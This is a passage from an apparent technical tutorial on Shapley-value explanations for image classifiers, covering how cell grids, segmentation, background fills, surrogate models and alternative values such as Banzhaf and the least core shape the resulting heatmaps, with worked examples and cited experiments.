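That stand-in leaves out the Shapley weights, the two constraints and the pairing of coalitions. Pairing would help with interactions between two cells, which left errors in another of the paper's experiments even without noise. But only the difference within each pair counts, so 300 runs provide about 150 equations. An analyst using paired sampling should therefore expect trouble once there are more than about half as many cells as runs. The SHAP library's default number of runs is always large enough to avoid this.

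### What happens with a trained network

Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) studied a real classifier in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, but with LIME rather than KernelSHAP. They trained a ResNet-50 to sort scanned documents into 16 types and explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms. They repeated each explanation with different random coalitions and measured how well the cell rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

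One layout combined boxes around the text with a grid over the rest of the page. The finer the grid, the more the ranking depended on the random draw. Agreement was 0.88 with a single cell for the rest of the page, 0.84 with a 4-by-4 grid, 0.76 with 10 by 10, 0.69 with 20 by 10 and 0.62 with 30 by 10. A plain 4-by-4 grid with no boxes around the text had the highest agreement, 0.98.

With a 4-by-4 grid, KernelSHAP ranks the cells in nearly the same order every time, but each cell covers a sixteenth of the page, so the map can't show whether the network used a line of text, a table or the margin. A map with one cell per pixel could in principle trace a single letter, but its estimates would be mostly noise with any ordinary number of model runs. For 10,000 pixels, the SHAP library's default is 22,048 runs, or about two per pixel.

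Smaller cells also have smaller effects, so the estimates have to be more precise. Halving the sides of a square cell splits it into four, and if its effect divides evenly, each new cell has a quarter of it. The error must then be four times smaller to stay in the same proportion to the effect. By the square-root rule from section two, that takes 16 times as many runs, assuming that the same number of runs produces about the same error on either grid.

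The number of samples needed to guarantee a stable explanation in theory grows much faster. For LIME, Garreau and Mardaoui's bound rises with the seventh power of the number of cells, so doubling the cells multiplies it by 128. They acknowledge that the guarantee is weak when there are many cells. The bound covers the worst case, and LIME usually stabilizes with far fewer samples.

### The partition explainer's tree of rectangles

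The SHAP library's partition explainer, the algorithm in its ResNet50 notebook, doesn't require a fixed number of cells. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) describes how the algorithm cuts the image in half across its longer side, then cuts each half in the same way until it reaches single pixels or uses up its budget. From the resulting tree of rectangles, it calculates Owen values, which are like Shapley values but average only over orders that keep each group together.

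For any one cell, this means that everything on the far side of a cut is either fully visible or fully hidden. Rashid and colleagues write the calculation as a recursion. Let T be a region that contains cell i, T₁ the half of it with the cell in it, T₂ the other half, and Q whatever is already visible outside T:

$$\Omega_i(Q,T)=\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q,T_1)+\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q\cup T_2,T_1)$$

If an image has quarters A and B on the left and C and D on the right, and the first cut separates left from right, then A's Owen value is the average of what A adds to a fully hidden image, to B alone, to C and D together, and to all three. To compute the values for all four quarters, the algorithm uses 12 of the 16 coalitions. It skips the four that show exactly one quarter from each side, such as A with C.

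If the score is 1 only when A, B and C are all visible, each has a Shapley value of 1/3. The Owen values are 1/4 for A, 1/4 for B and 1/2 for C, because each side of the image first gets half the credit, and A and B share a side. If the first cut had separated top from bottom, with A and C on top, B would get 1/2 instead. A strawberry lying across the middle of a photograph can therefore be brighter on one side of the midline only because of where the cut falls.

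The result is even starker in the majority game, where grouping A with B in the tree gives them Owen values of 1/2 each and gives C zero. A group's Owen values always add up to the value it would get as a single cell, so grouping A and B here has the same effect as merging them, even though the map still shows them separately.

These restrictions sharply reduce the number of runs. A full tree with 64 equal cells takes 2,730 runs plus the two end points, while exact Shapley values for 64 cells would take 2^64. But each further round of cuts roughly quadruples the number of runs, and going down to every pixel of a 256-by-256 image would take about 2.9 billion. Because its runs are limited, the software splits regions selectively. According to Rashid and colleagues, it next splits whichever region has the largest total value.

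This puts small cells where the scores are far from zero, which is an advantage over a fixed grid. But if a rectangle contains one cue for the class and an equally strong cue against it, its total score is close to zero, so the algorithm may never split it and may miss both cues.

### Cells that follow the image

Rectangles don't follow the contents of the picture, so Rashid and colleagues replace them with a tree of regions built from the image. Their method starts with single pixels and repeatedly merges neighbouring regions, giving priority to pairs that are similar in colour, small and compact. It then uses the same Owen recursion and selective splitting as the partition explainer. If an object has a fairly uniform colour, this tree can isolate it in a few cuts, while a tree of rectangles may need many.

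The test used an artificial model whose score is the fraction of an object's pixels that are visible. On 574 ImageNet photographs, the colour-based tree scored better than the rectangles at each of three budgets, and the rectangles needed much larger budgets to match it. The comparison is fair for this model because the right answer is known. But the model relies on the whole object and nothing else, which favours object-shaped cells.

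With trained networks, the comparison is less one-sided. Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026), in *MorphoSHAP*, compared several kinds of cells on five sets of images and three networks. They used insertion and deletion scores, which track the classifier's output as the analyst restores or hides regions in the order the map ranks them. These are their averages for ImageNet:

| Cells | Values | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
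|---|---|---|---|
| Light and dark regions | KernelSHAP | 0.553 | 0.406 |
| SLIC superpixels, target 50 | KernelSHAP | 0.736 | 0.223 |
| Tree of rectangles | Owen | 0.847 | 0.280 |
| Colour-based tree | Owen | 0.792 | 0.175 |
| Nested shapes | KernelSHAP | 0.876 | 0.126 |

The first two rows use the same estimator, networks and budget of 1,024 coalitions, and differ only in their cells. Superpixels did better than a division into light and dark on both scores, in this set of images and in the other four. However, the light-and-dark division is very coarse, so the comparison changes the number of cells as well as their shape.

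Which of the two trees does better depends on the score. The colour-based tree had the better deletion score on four of the five sets of images, and the rectangle-based tree had the better insertion score on four of the five. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that following the image's contours is simply more accurate.

The last row shows the paper's own method, which finds connected light and dark shapes at several sizes and treats each one as a cell. The shapes can overlap. For example, an eye might be one cell and the head around it another, so revealing the eye adds nothing if the head is already visible. Prabhakaran and colleagues test this method by restoring and hiding its own shapes, but they test the other methods on those methods' own regions. This difference could explain some of its lead.

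The paper also tests different settings of the method on 200 images. Raising the number of coalitions from 32 to 4,096 increased the insertion score only from 0.871 to 0.875. The choice of cells had a much larger effect, with scores between 0.737 and 0.898 for different ranges of shape sizes.

### Whose idea of an object?

The main argument for image-shaped cells is that hiding one answers a question people ask, such as how the score changes without the strawberry, while hiding a square that covers half a strawberry and half a plate does not. Image-shaped cells also avoid splitting a pattern and spreading its credit across the pieces.

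Superpixel cells come from a segmentation algorithm, and the classifier may not divide the picture in the same way. A network might respond to a texture that runs across several superpixels, or to the boundary between a cat and a lawn, and neither would be a cell. If one cell contains the whole cat, the map will outline the cat neatly even if the network only used an ear, because the sharp edge in the heatmap comes from the segmentation. Hiding the cell can also leave a white, cat-shaped silhouette, which a network might still recognise.

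People seem to prefer maps with sharp edges. Rashid and colleagues asked 20 graduate students to rank maps from four methods by how much they helped them understand the model's prediction. The students put the colour-based tree first in 51% of the rankings and the tree of rectangles first in 6%, and in later discussions they mentioned the colour-based tree's clear and crisp appearance. This is evidence that its maps are more plausible, in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, but not that they are more faithful.

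One response is to let the classifier help choose the cells. In *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026) first divide the image along its edges, then show the classifier each region on its own and merge neighbours with similar scores. They want a tree of regions in which any region that contains a recognisable part of a dog also counts as a dog. They point out that rectangles don't guarantee this.

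It is a sensible aim, but the method doesn't guarantee it either. The proof assumes that a merged region's score is the average of its parts' scores. In the cat picture, the head alone scores 0.5 and the body alone 0.2, but together they score 0.9, not 0.35. The merging rule can also confuse parts of an object with background, because parts that the classifier recognises only in combination can score about as low as background on their own. The lawn alone scores 0.1, which is closer to the body's score than the head's is, so if all three regions touched, the rule would join the body to the lawn first.

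The results are also mixed. On ImageNet photographs with outlined objects, the O-Shap maps overlapped the outlines more than ordinary SHAP maps did (0.34 against 0.28), but matched the objects' bounding boxes less well (0.47 against 0.61). Both measures are valid only if the network relies on the object, which is often what the analyst is trying to find out. Zhou and colleagues compare their cells with rectangles and SLIC superpixels only through example heatmaps.

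### Text boxes and organs

Knowing what the images contain can help in choosing cells. SLIC and similar algorithms were designed for natural scenes, and on a scanned page they tend to break up the layout. Telnoff and colleagues found that repeated runs agreed more when the cells were boxes around the text (0.93) than when they came from SLIC (0.79) or Quickshift, another superpixel algorithm (0.43). The plain 4-by-4 grid scored higher still, so the number of cells may explain much of the difference.

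This collection of documents has a known shortcut, because identification codes printed on the pages help to predict the document type. The more important difference between the maps was that those with text boxes as cells showed the network's use of these codes, while superpixel maps often obscured it. Telnoff and colleagues conclude that the segmentation is part of the explanation method and not a neutral first step. They cite earlier studies, going back to Schallner and colleagues in 2019, which also suggest that segmentation can substantially affect the quality of explanations.

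The text boxes worked well because the shortcut was a piece of text. If the network had relied on a stain or on the shading at the edge of the scan, the boxes would have had no such advantage. An analyst usually chooses cells before knowing what the shortcut is.

The same problem arises in 3D medical scans. Brioso, Sichili and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, explain a network that outlines lymph nodes and the spleen in CT scans. They tried three kinds of cells on eight test patients: whole organs, a regular grid of small blocks, and the same blocks cut along organ boundaries. Each explanation used about nine cells with whole organs and typically several hundred with either kind of block.

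The organ maps used 1,000 coalitions and the block maps used 2,000, numbers chosen after checking how stable the estimates were. Nine cells have only 512 possible coalitions, so 1,000 is enough to calculate the organs' Shapley values exactly. With several hundred blocks, 2,000 coalitions amount to fewer than ten per block.

The regular blocks often did best on tests that hide cells in ranked order. Maps based on organs were easier to interpret clinically, because a doctor can make more sense of an error attributed to the liver than one attributed to block 217. They were also particularly good at highlighting what drives false positives. But the organ outlines come from a second network, TotalSegmentator, so its mistakes carry over into the explanation. Brioso and colleagues accept that no way of dividing the scan can perfectly match the internal representation of the network being explained.

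### Reporting more than one grid

Since no single grid is right for every cue, an analyst should publish maps at several sizes and state the number of cells and runs for each. It helps if the grids are nested, so that each large cell consists of whole smaller ones, as with 4 by 4, 8 by 8 and 16 by 16. The background should stay the same for every grid, which is difficult with LIME's average-colour filling because even the fully hidden picture changes with the grid.

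The number of model runs needs to grow with the number of cells. The SHAP library's default rises only from 2,080 runs for 16 cells to 2,560 for 256, so the runs per cell drop from 130 to 10. If the finest map changes noticeably with a new random seed, the analyst needs more runs before comparing it with the coarser ones.

With nested grids, the analyst can also add up the small cells' shares inside each large cell and compare the sum with the large cell's own share. With exact values, the two can differ only if the classifier responds to combinations of three or more small cells that cross the large cell's edge. In the majority game, A and B add up to 2/3 on the fine grid but get 1 when merged into a single cell. A gap larger than the sampling error means that the large cell's edge cuts through something the classifier uses as a unit.

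Shifting the grid by half a cell is another way to test for the same problem. In the earlier example, the strawberry ranks first when it fits in one cell of a coarse grid, but the leaf ranks first when the strawberry is split across four cells. An analyst who published only one of those maps would report a ranking that depends on where the grid lines happened to fall.

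## Changing the background: black, white, blurred or inpainted cells

A cell's effect on the score is the difference between the score with the cell shown and the score with the background covering it, so the background matters as much as the cell. Even with a fixed grid and exact Shapley values, changing the background can turn a cell's share from positive to negative.

### A cell the colour of the paint

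The simplest classifier is enough to show this. Suppose its score is a weighted sum of the cells' brightness, where x is 0 for a black cell and 1 for a white one:

$$f(x)=c+\sum_i w_i x_i$$

Hiding cell i replaces its brightness with the background's, b. Revealing it again changes the score by the same amount whichever other cells are visible, so that amount is also the average over all orders:

$$\phi_i=w_i(x_i-b)$$

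Here are the shares of two cells, both with a weight of 1:

| Background | Dark cell (0.2) | Bright cell (0.9) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Dark grey (0.2) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Mid-grey (0.5) | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| White (1) | −0.8 | −0.1 | −0.9 |

The classifier treats the two cells identically, but their Shapley values depend on the background. Each row is a correct set of these values. On black, the bright cell seems to matter most. On white, the dark cell has the largest value in magnitude, and it counts against the class. On dark grey, the dark cell's value is zero.

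In any model, linear or not, a cell that already has exactly the background's colour gets a share of zero, however much the model uses it, because hiding it leaves the picture unchanged. A dog's black nose, for example, disappears from a map made with a black background. Averaging the black and white maps doesn't solve the problem for the linear classifier, because the average equals the mid-grey row, where a mid-grey cell would get zero instead. Averaging should help more with a deep network, whose response to grey need not be halfway between its responses to black and white.

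The zero is arguably correct as a measure of what this cell adds compared with a patch of the same grey, but people reading a heatmap rarely have that comparison in mind.

The apple and strawberry tutorial hides cells by painting them white, so any part of its photograph that is already pure white gets no credit. If the fruit lies on a white backdrop, the map can't show whether VGG16 uses the backdrop. If the fruit lies on a wooden table, the table's cells can get credit, but the partly hidden copies of the photograph have white holes in the wood.

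White also affects colours unequally. A pure red pixel has the maximum red value and no green or blue, so painting it white changes only the green and blue channels, while painting it black changes only the red. If a detector just added up the red channel, KernelSHAP would give a pure red strawberry full credit when hidden cells are painted black and none when they are painted white.

### Squares that look like a crossword

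In 2020, Pascal Sturmfels, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee found that maps made with integrated gradients could change significantly with the baseline colour, a result cited in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022). Integrated gradients adds up a network's sensitivity along a path from a baseline image to the photograph, so it needs a "blank" picture, as KernelSHAP does.

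In the linear example, the paint only shifts the point of comparison, but with a real network the painted squares can also look like evidence for another class. Jain and colleagues blacked out patches of 16 by 16 pixels in 10,000 ImageNet photographs and ran ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on the results. With a random half of each picture hidden, its predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. It classified a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. Once a quarter of the picture was hidden, the network's new predictions were mostly unrelated to what remained visible.

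Jain and colleagues call this effect missingness bias. It also appeared when they filled the hidden patches with the dataset's average colour, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel. Blurring the patches reduced the bias, but a blurred patch still contains information. The researchers could often guess the class of a completely blurred photograph.

A version of VGG-16, the network the tutorial uses, showed the same bias. The effect was weaker with very large patches, so a map with only 50 cells may be less affected.

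Suppose the painted squares lower the score by an amount that depends only on how many there are. The cells are interchangeable in that part of the game, so by symmetry and additivity each cell's Shapley value rises by an equal share of the drop. If painting all 50 cells lowers the score by 0.5 in this way, every cell gains 0.01, including a patch of empty sky, and the ranking stays the same. But resemblance to a crossword depends on how the squares are arranged, and an effect that depends on arrangement can give some cells more undeserved credit than others.

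Jain and colleagues measured how much the background colour changes LIME's maps, using eight colours for each photograph. For ResNet-50, the top-ranked cells from two colours agreed barely more than two random rankings would. Some of that disagreement may be sampling noise, because they used 1,000 runs for 196 cells, or about five per cell. Even so, the result counts against publishing a single map made with one colour.

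They compared this network with a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and converts each one into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. A convolutional network slides its filters over a complete rectangle of pixels, so it needs a value at every point, but a transformer can process a smaller set of tokens. The analyst can therefore drop the tokens of the hidden patches instead of painting over them. The transformer then usually kept its original prediction or moved to a related one, such as sea slug for the flatworm.

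With dropped tokens, the transformer's maps were also the same for all eight colours, because dropping a token involves no colour. Blacking out pixels instead gives a fairer comparison with the ResNet. The transformer then still showed much less bias than the ResNet, though more than it did with dropped tokens.

### Five ways to fill a hole

Training partly explains the contrast between the two architectures. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) compared two ResNet-50s and a vision transformer. One ResNet had standard training, and the other had a newer recipe that alters the training images much more heavily.

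They filled the hidden cells in five ways:

- the average colour of the dataset
- the same region of a random training photograph
- a single colour drawn from the photograph itself
- a simple inpainting algorithm that extends the surrounding pixels
- a diffusion model, which generates realistic content to fit the rest of the picture

To compare these choices, Blücher and colleagues hid more and more cells at random, tracked the probability of the class the model had predicted for the whole photograph, and averaged it over all amounts of hiding. Changing what filled the hidden cells typically moved this average by 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of cells, 0.055 for the model and 0.037 for the shape of the cells. These figures depend on which options they tried, but the fill clearly had the largest effect.

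People can't judge by eye how well a background will work. The average-colour fill looks nothing like a natural photograph, and the standard ResNet's confidence dropped quickly with it. But the ResNet with the newer training remained confident even with much of the picture covered, apparently because it had learned to ignore uninformative patches. Patches from real photographs worked badly because, although each was realistic, together they gave the model evidence for several classes at once.

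The diffusion model preserved the original prediction best. But given half a dog, it may paint in the other half, which restores much of what hiding the cell was meant to remove. Dropping tokens from the transformer can't restore the dog, yet it led to similar predictions and internal activations. This agreement between two very different methods is the study's best evidence that realistic filling approximates actually removing the cell.

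How well a fill works also depends on the size and shape of the cells. Flat colours did better with large cells, and inpainting did better with small ones, where it has more visible surroundings to copy. Object-shaped cells made the flat colours look more reliable, probably because the outline of a painted-over object still reveals what it is.

Blücher and colleagues then calculated Shapley values for the standard ResNet on 25 cells, alongside two simpler occlusion methods and several methods based on gradients or backpropagation. They scored each map by hiding cells in ranked order, and these scores also depend on what fills the hidden cells. When the test used simple inpainting, Shapley maps made with inpainting scored 0.47 and those made with the average colour scored 0.40. When the test used the average colour, the maps made with the average colour scored 0.04 higher. Each fill scored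 better when the test used the same fill, so these results don't show which fill is right.

Still, the lowest score for Shapley maps in the inpainting test was 0.40, above the 0.35 of the best method of any other kind. This suggests that maps made with different fills agree on much of the ranking, at least for 25 large cells. The score uses only the order of the cells, so it can't detect a background that changes the signs or sizes of the shares but keeps their order.

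### Three questions about a hidden cell

A more realistic fill may seem better in every way, but it changes the question that the map answers. Consider a photograph with one cell of boat and one of water. The classifier's score is 1 if it sees a boat and 0 otherwise, and it ignores the water completely. Half of all photographs contain a boat, but 90% of those with water do. The analyst has three options for the hidden cells:

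| Fill for hidden cells | Score with both hidden | Boat visible | Water visible | Boat's share | Water's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed colour | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Patches from other photographs | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Plausible completions | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

These rows are the baseline, marginal and conditional games from section two. The baseline game compares the boat with a patch of solid color, and the marginal game compares it with whatever usually occupies that part of a photograph. The conditional game fills in hidden cells to fit the visible ones, so when the water is visible, the filled-in part contains a boat nine times out of ten. Seeing the water therefore raises the expected score, and the water receives an attribution of 0.2 even though the classifier never uses it.

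Researchers also call the conditional version observational or on-manifold, and the marginal version interventional or off-manifold. The data manifold is the small set of realistic images among all possible pixel patterns. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the marginal version for almost all uses because the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version for risk management because the marginal one depends on inputs that never occur.

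Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, make the strongest case for completions. They argue that a network's output on a picture spliced together from unrelated images is uncontrolled, so explanations based on it are "garbage-in-garbage-out". To test this, they built a dataset whose 20 numerical features agree except in rare outliers, where the first five disagree with the rest. A detector found every outlier. The five disagreeing features should have received the five largest shares, but with spliced inputs they did not in a quarter of cases when there was very little noise, and in two-thirds when there was more. Splicing had itself created new outliers, so completions led to far fewer errors.

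Frye and colleagues' second argument is more contentious. They trained a network to predict income from census data, then fine-tuned it with a penalty on changing its output when the recorded sex changed. The fine-tuned network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the data. With splices, sex's share of the explanation fell to zero, but with completions, the two networks had similar explanations. Frye and colleagues conclude that splices hide a remaining bias. But the zero is also accurate for the sex input itself, which the fine-tuned network had learned to ignore while compensating with correlated inputs.

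Kumar and colleagues call this the indirect influence debate. It matters for photographs with shortcuts. Suppose every picture of a horse has a watermark and no other picture does. One classifier looks only at the horse and another only at the watermark. They give identical scores on every realistic photograph, and completions are always realistic, so their conditional maps are identical too. Paint or splices can show a horse without its watermark, and the two classifiers would score that image differently.

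Frye and colleagues prove that as a classifier approaches the best possible predictor, its conditional Shapley values come to describe how the information in the data relates to the labels. They checked this on a survey of drug use by training a separate model for each of the 1,024 combinations of ten features. Shapley values based on the accuracy of those models agreed with the conditional Shapley values of a single model. Conditional values are therefore useful for studying the data, but much less useful for finding which of several equally informative cues a particular network uses.

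They also made maps for a classifier of handwritten digits. The maps made with completions showed the pen strokes clearly, while the others were fainter and more scattered. This makes the maps with completions more plausible, but it is little evidence that they are faithful, since the strokes contain the information about the digit whether or not the network relies on them.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between interventional and conditional shares depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model to predict mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, so its interventional share was zero, but its conditional share was nonzero because it correlates with the inputs. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response to a drug, ranking genes by conditional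 shares found more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional shares. In a model of loan defaults, resetting an applicant's top-ranked features to their average values reduced the predicted risk much faster with the interventional ranking.

The loan result was close to guaranteed, because for a linear model with an average background, the interventional share is exactly the change that resetting a feature causes, as in the formula for the dark and bright cells. But Chen and colleagues' general conclusion seems right. They recommend being "true to the model" whenever the aim is to explain the model itself, and a claim about reliance has that aim. The drawback is that the evidence comes from unnatural pictures.

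An analyst could also report both the interventional and conditional versions. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) proposes a decomposition that unifies them. In the boat example, subtracting the interventional shares from the conditional ones shows that the correlation moved 0.2 from the boat to the water. But the conditional shares are hard to estimate, which *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) lists as their main disadvantage.

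### Training a network to accept gaps

For images, the obvious way to estimate conditional values is to have a generative model fill in the hidden cells, but this takes a lot of computation. When Blücher and colleagues compared Shapley values made with every computationally feasible fill, they left out the diffusion model, even though there were only 25 cells. Also, if the generative model tends to put boats on water, the water cells get credit for the boats it adds.

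Frye and colleagues found a cheaper route, which is to train a second network, called a surrogate, to predict the original network's output from a partly hidden picture. The surrogate g sees only the visible cells, and training penalises the squared difference between its output and the original's output for the whole picture. The best guess under such a penalty is an average, so a perfect surrogate returns

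$$g(x_S)=E[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$$

This is the conditional value function, obtained without generating any patches. On handwritten digits, the surrogate's squared error was 0.012, compared with 0.026 for the generative model and 0.045 for splicing.

The learned estimator FastSHAP uses a surrogate by default. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, tested it on photographs from ten ImageNet classes, with a ResNet-50 and a 14-by-14 grid. They also ran ordinary KernelSHAP, once with hidden cells set to zero and once with the surrogate. When they revealed the highest-ranked cells first, the average agreement with the original predictions was 0.77 for the zero background and 0.82 for the surrogate. When they hid those cells first, it was 0.68 and 0.61, where lower is better. The surrogate did better both times, but the test favoured it because the network used to score the results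 had also been trained on masked pictures in much the same way.

Training the surrogate took 73 minutes. Training FastSHAP took 146 minutes, and it then explained 1,000 photographs in under three seconds. KernelSHAP with the zero background took about 18 hours to explain the same photographs.

Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, apply the same idea to transformers. Their method, ViT-Shapley, hides patches by blocking the network's attention to them, which has much the same effect as dropping tokens. When less than a quarter of the patches were hidden, most hiding methods worked well without further training. As more were hidden, networks without this training gave predictions that moved steadily away from those for the whole image, so they recommend fine-tuning the network on masked images.

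Jain and colleagues had concluded that transformers don't need this step, but they looked at predicted labels, while Covert and colleagues compared the full probabilities. A label can stay the same while its probability falls from 0.95 to 0.6. KernelSHAP explains a probability or a logit, so the stricter measure is the relevant one here. Covert and colleagues also found that, after fine-tuning, setting the hidden patches to zero worked as well as blocking attention. Fine-tuning the network to handle hidden patches therefore seems to matter more than how the analyst hides them.

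KernelSHAP still needs many model runs even when hidden cells are handled realistically. Covert and colleagues report that it took more than 100,000 runs to converge for a transformer with 196 patches. The SHAP library's default for that many cells is 2,440.

A more basic objection to both FastSHAP and ViT-Shapley is that their maps explain the surrogate, which may not work in the same way as the original model (Fan, Yang and Ma, 2026, *Enhancing Interpretability for Vision Models via Shapley Value Optimization*). The problem can be serious, as with the classifier that looks only at the watermark. When the watermark is hidden and the horse is visible, its surrogate must still learn to output "horse", because the full picture always had a watermark. The surrogate's map therefore credits the horse, which the original classifier ignores. Better training won't help, because a perfect surrogate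 should do the same.

Fan and colleagues avoid the second network by training the classifier itself on masked pictures, with an added penalty that makes it output Shapley values for the patches. On ImageNet, their transformer reached 76.8% accuracy and their ResNet-50 reached 76.3%, compared with 75.0% and 75.3% for the ordinary versions. This method suits someone who is about to build a classifier. Applying it to a classifier already in use means replacing the network and explaining the replacement. Jain and colleagues make the same point about retraining with blacked-out patches, which largely removed missingness bias from their ResNet but took about 20 hours on four GPUs.

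### Hiding less of the picture

Another remedy keeps the original network and hides fewer cells at a time. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, introduce a method called FIxLIP for models such as CLIP, which score how well an image matches a caption. It replaces the Shapley value's average over orders with a simpler rule, in which every other cell is visible with probability p:

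$$\beta_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}p^{|S|}(1-p)^{n-1-|S|}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

This is the weighted Banzhaf value. With p at 0.7 and a 7-by-7 grid, a sampled picture shows about 34 of the 49 patches on average, and fewer than 1% of sampled pictures show less than half of them. KernelSHAP's samples include many nearly blank pictures.

The cat picture from section one shows the cost. Its head adds 0.4 without the body and 0.7 with it, so its Banzhaf value is 0.4 + 0.3p:

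| p | Head | Body | Lawn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.92 |

The true change in score is 0.80, so the shares add up correctly only when p is 0.5, and only because this picture happens to have no effects that involve three cells. As p approaches 1, the values approach those from hiding one cell at a time, so backup cues disappear from the map. For example, if either of two strawberries is enough for the full score, each has a Shapley value of 0.5, but a Banzhaf value of 0.3 when p is 0.7 and 0.1 when p is 0.9.

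FIxLIP also gives a value to each pair of cells or words, to show which part of the image goes with which part of the caption. In tests on CLIP, setting p to 0.7 gave the most faithful results when up to half of the input was hidden, and 0.3 was best when more was hidden, as expected from the weights. In a separate test with several objects in one image, pairwise values with p at 0.7 scored about the same as pairwise Shapley values (0.83 each with one object, 0.85 and 0.86 with four). The advantage of the Banzhaf version is therefore mostly control over how much of the picture is missing, along with faster computation for models that process images and text separately.

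The analyst still has to decide what a hidden patch looks like. If a matching dark background replaces a dark cell, the cell's Banzhaf value is zero for every p, as is its Shapley value.

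## When the Shapley values are exact and the reading is still wrong

Suppose an analyst has settled on a grid and a background, and can afford to run the classifier on every coalition. The map then shows exact Shapley values, with no sampling error. The smallest interesting case is a picture with two cells, A and B, which takes only four runs. Here are five possible classifiers:

| Rule | none | A | B | A, B | Share of A | Share of B | Effect of hiding only A |
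|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either cell is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Each cell adds half | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Both cells are needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| The cells cancel | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Neither cell matters | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first three classifiers have identical maps, but hiding A costs the first one nothing and the third one everything.

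An exact map can be misread when features are redundant. If a photograph of a horse has the same watermark in two corners, and the classifier needs only one of them, each watermark gets half the credit. An analyst who covers one to check the map will see no change in the prediction, and may conclude that the classifier doesn't use watermarks. The analyst would have to cover both to see that it does.

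The fourth row is cancellation. Imagine a photograph of a bicycle, with one cell for each wheel, and a classifier whose "unicycle" score is 1 when exactly one wheel is visible and 0 otherwise. Adding a wheel to the blank photograph raises the score by 1, and adding it when the other wheel is already visible lowers the score by 1. These effects cancel, so both wheels get a Shapley value of zero, even though covering either one in the full photograph changes the score from 0 to 1. The null-player property guarantees that a cell that never affects the score gets zero, but a cell can also get zero while affecting the score a great deal. Exact cancellation is probably rare in real photographs, but partial cancellation is enough to make a strong cue look weak.

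Rankings can mislead in a similar way. In *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value*, Czarnecki, Korniak and colleagues (2026) describe a game in which three players together produce 2 and another two together produce 1. The Shapley values are 2/3 for each of the first three and 1/2 for each of the other two. A heatmap of the top three cells would leave out the pair, which produces a third of the total.

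### Paying every coalition what it can earn

The pair can produce 1 by itself but receives nothing. Game theorists have an alternative to the Shapley value, called the *core*, that rules out this kind of shortfall. To define it, we first subtract the blank picture's score from every coalition's score, so that the empty coalition is worth 0. A set of shares is in the core if the shares add up to the full total and no coalition's members receive less than the coalition scores by itself.

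In the cat picture from section one, the head must then get at least 0.4, the body at least 0.1, and the two together at least 0.8. Since the total is 0.8, the lawn gets nothing, and the head can get anything from 0.4 to 0.7. The head's Shapley value, 0.55, is the midpoint of that range.

With redundancy, the core is empty. A and B can each score 1 alone, so each is owed 1, and there is only 1 to share. The *least core* solves this by letting every coalition fall short by up to some amount ε, and making ε as small as possible:

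$$\min_{x,\,\varepsilon\ge 0}\ \varepsilon\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i\in N}x_i=v(N),\qquad \sum_{i\in S}x_i\ge v(S)-\varepsilon\ \text{ for every } S$$

In the redundancy case, the smallest ε is 0.5 and each share is 0.5. In the cancellation case, the smallest ε is 1 and both shares are 0. These shares equal the Shapley values, so the least core does not help with either problem.

It also usually allows more than one set of shares, so the analyst needs a further rule, called a selector, to choose among them. The most common selector picks the shares with the smallest sum of squares, which makes them as equal as the constraints allow. In the cat picture, it gives the head and the body 0.4 each, although the head alone raises the score four times as much as the body alone. Another selector, the nucleolus, makes the largest shortfall as small as possible, then the next largest, and so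 on. It gives the head 0.55 and the body 0.25, the same as their Shapley values.

### A harmful cell with a positive share

The case for the least core depends on a different kind of game. *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan, 2026) gives an example with six players, which could be cells. Four useful cells add 6, 8, 12 and 14 to the score, and two distractors add 5 each. A bonus of 60 is added only when all four useful cells are visible and both distractors are hidden.

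The whole picture scores 50, and hiding both distractors doubles the score to 100. Even so, each distractor has a Shapley value of +3. It adds 5 in every order and removes the bonus only when it comes after all four useful cells and before the other distractor. That happens in one order out of 30, which lowers its average contribution from 5 to 3.

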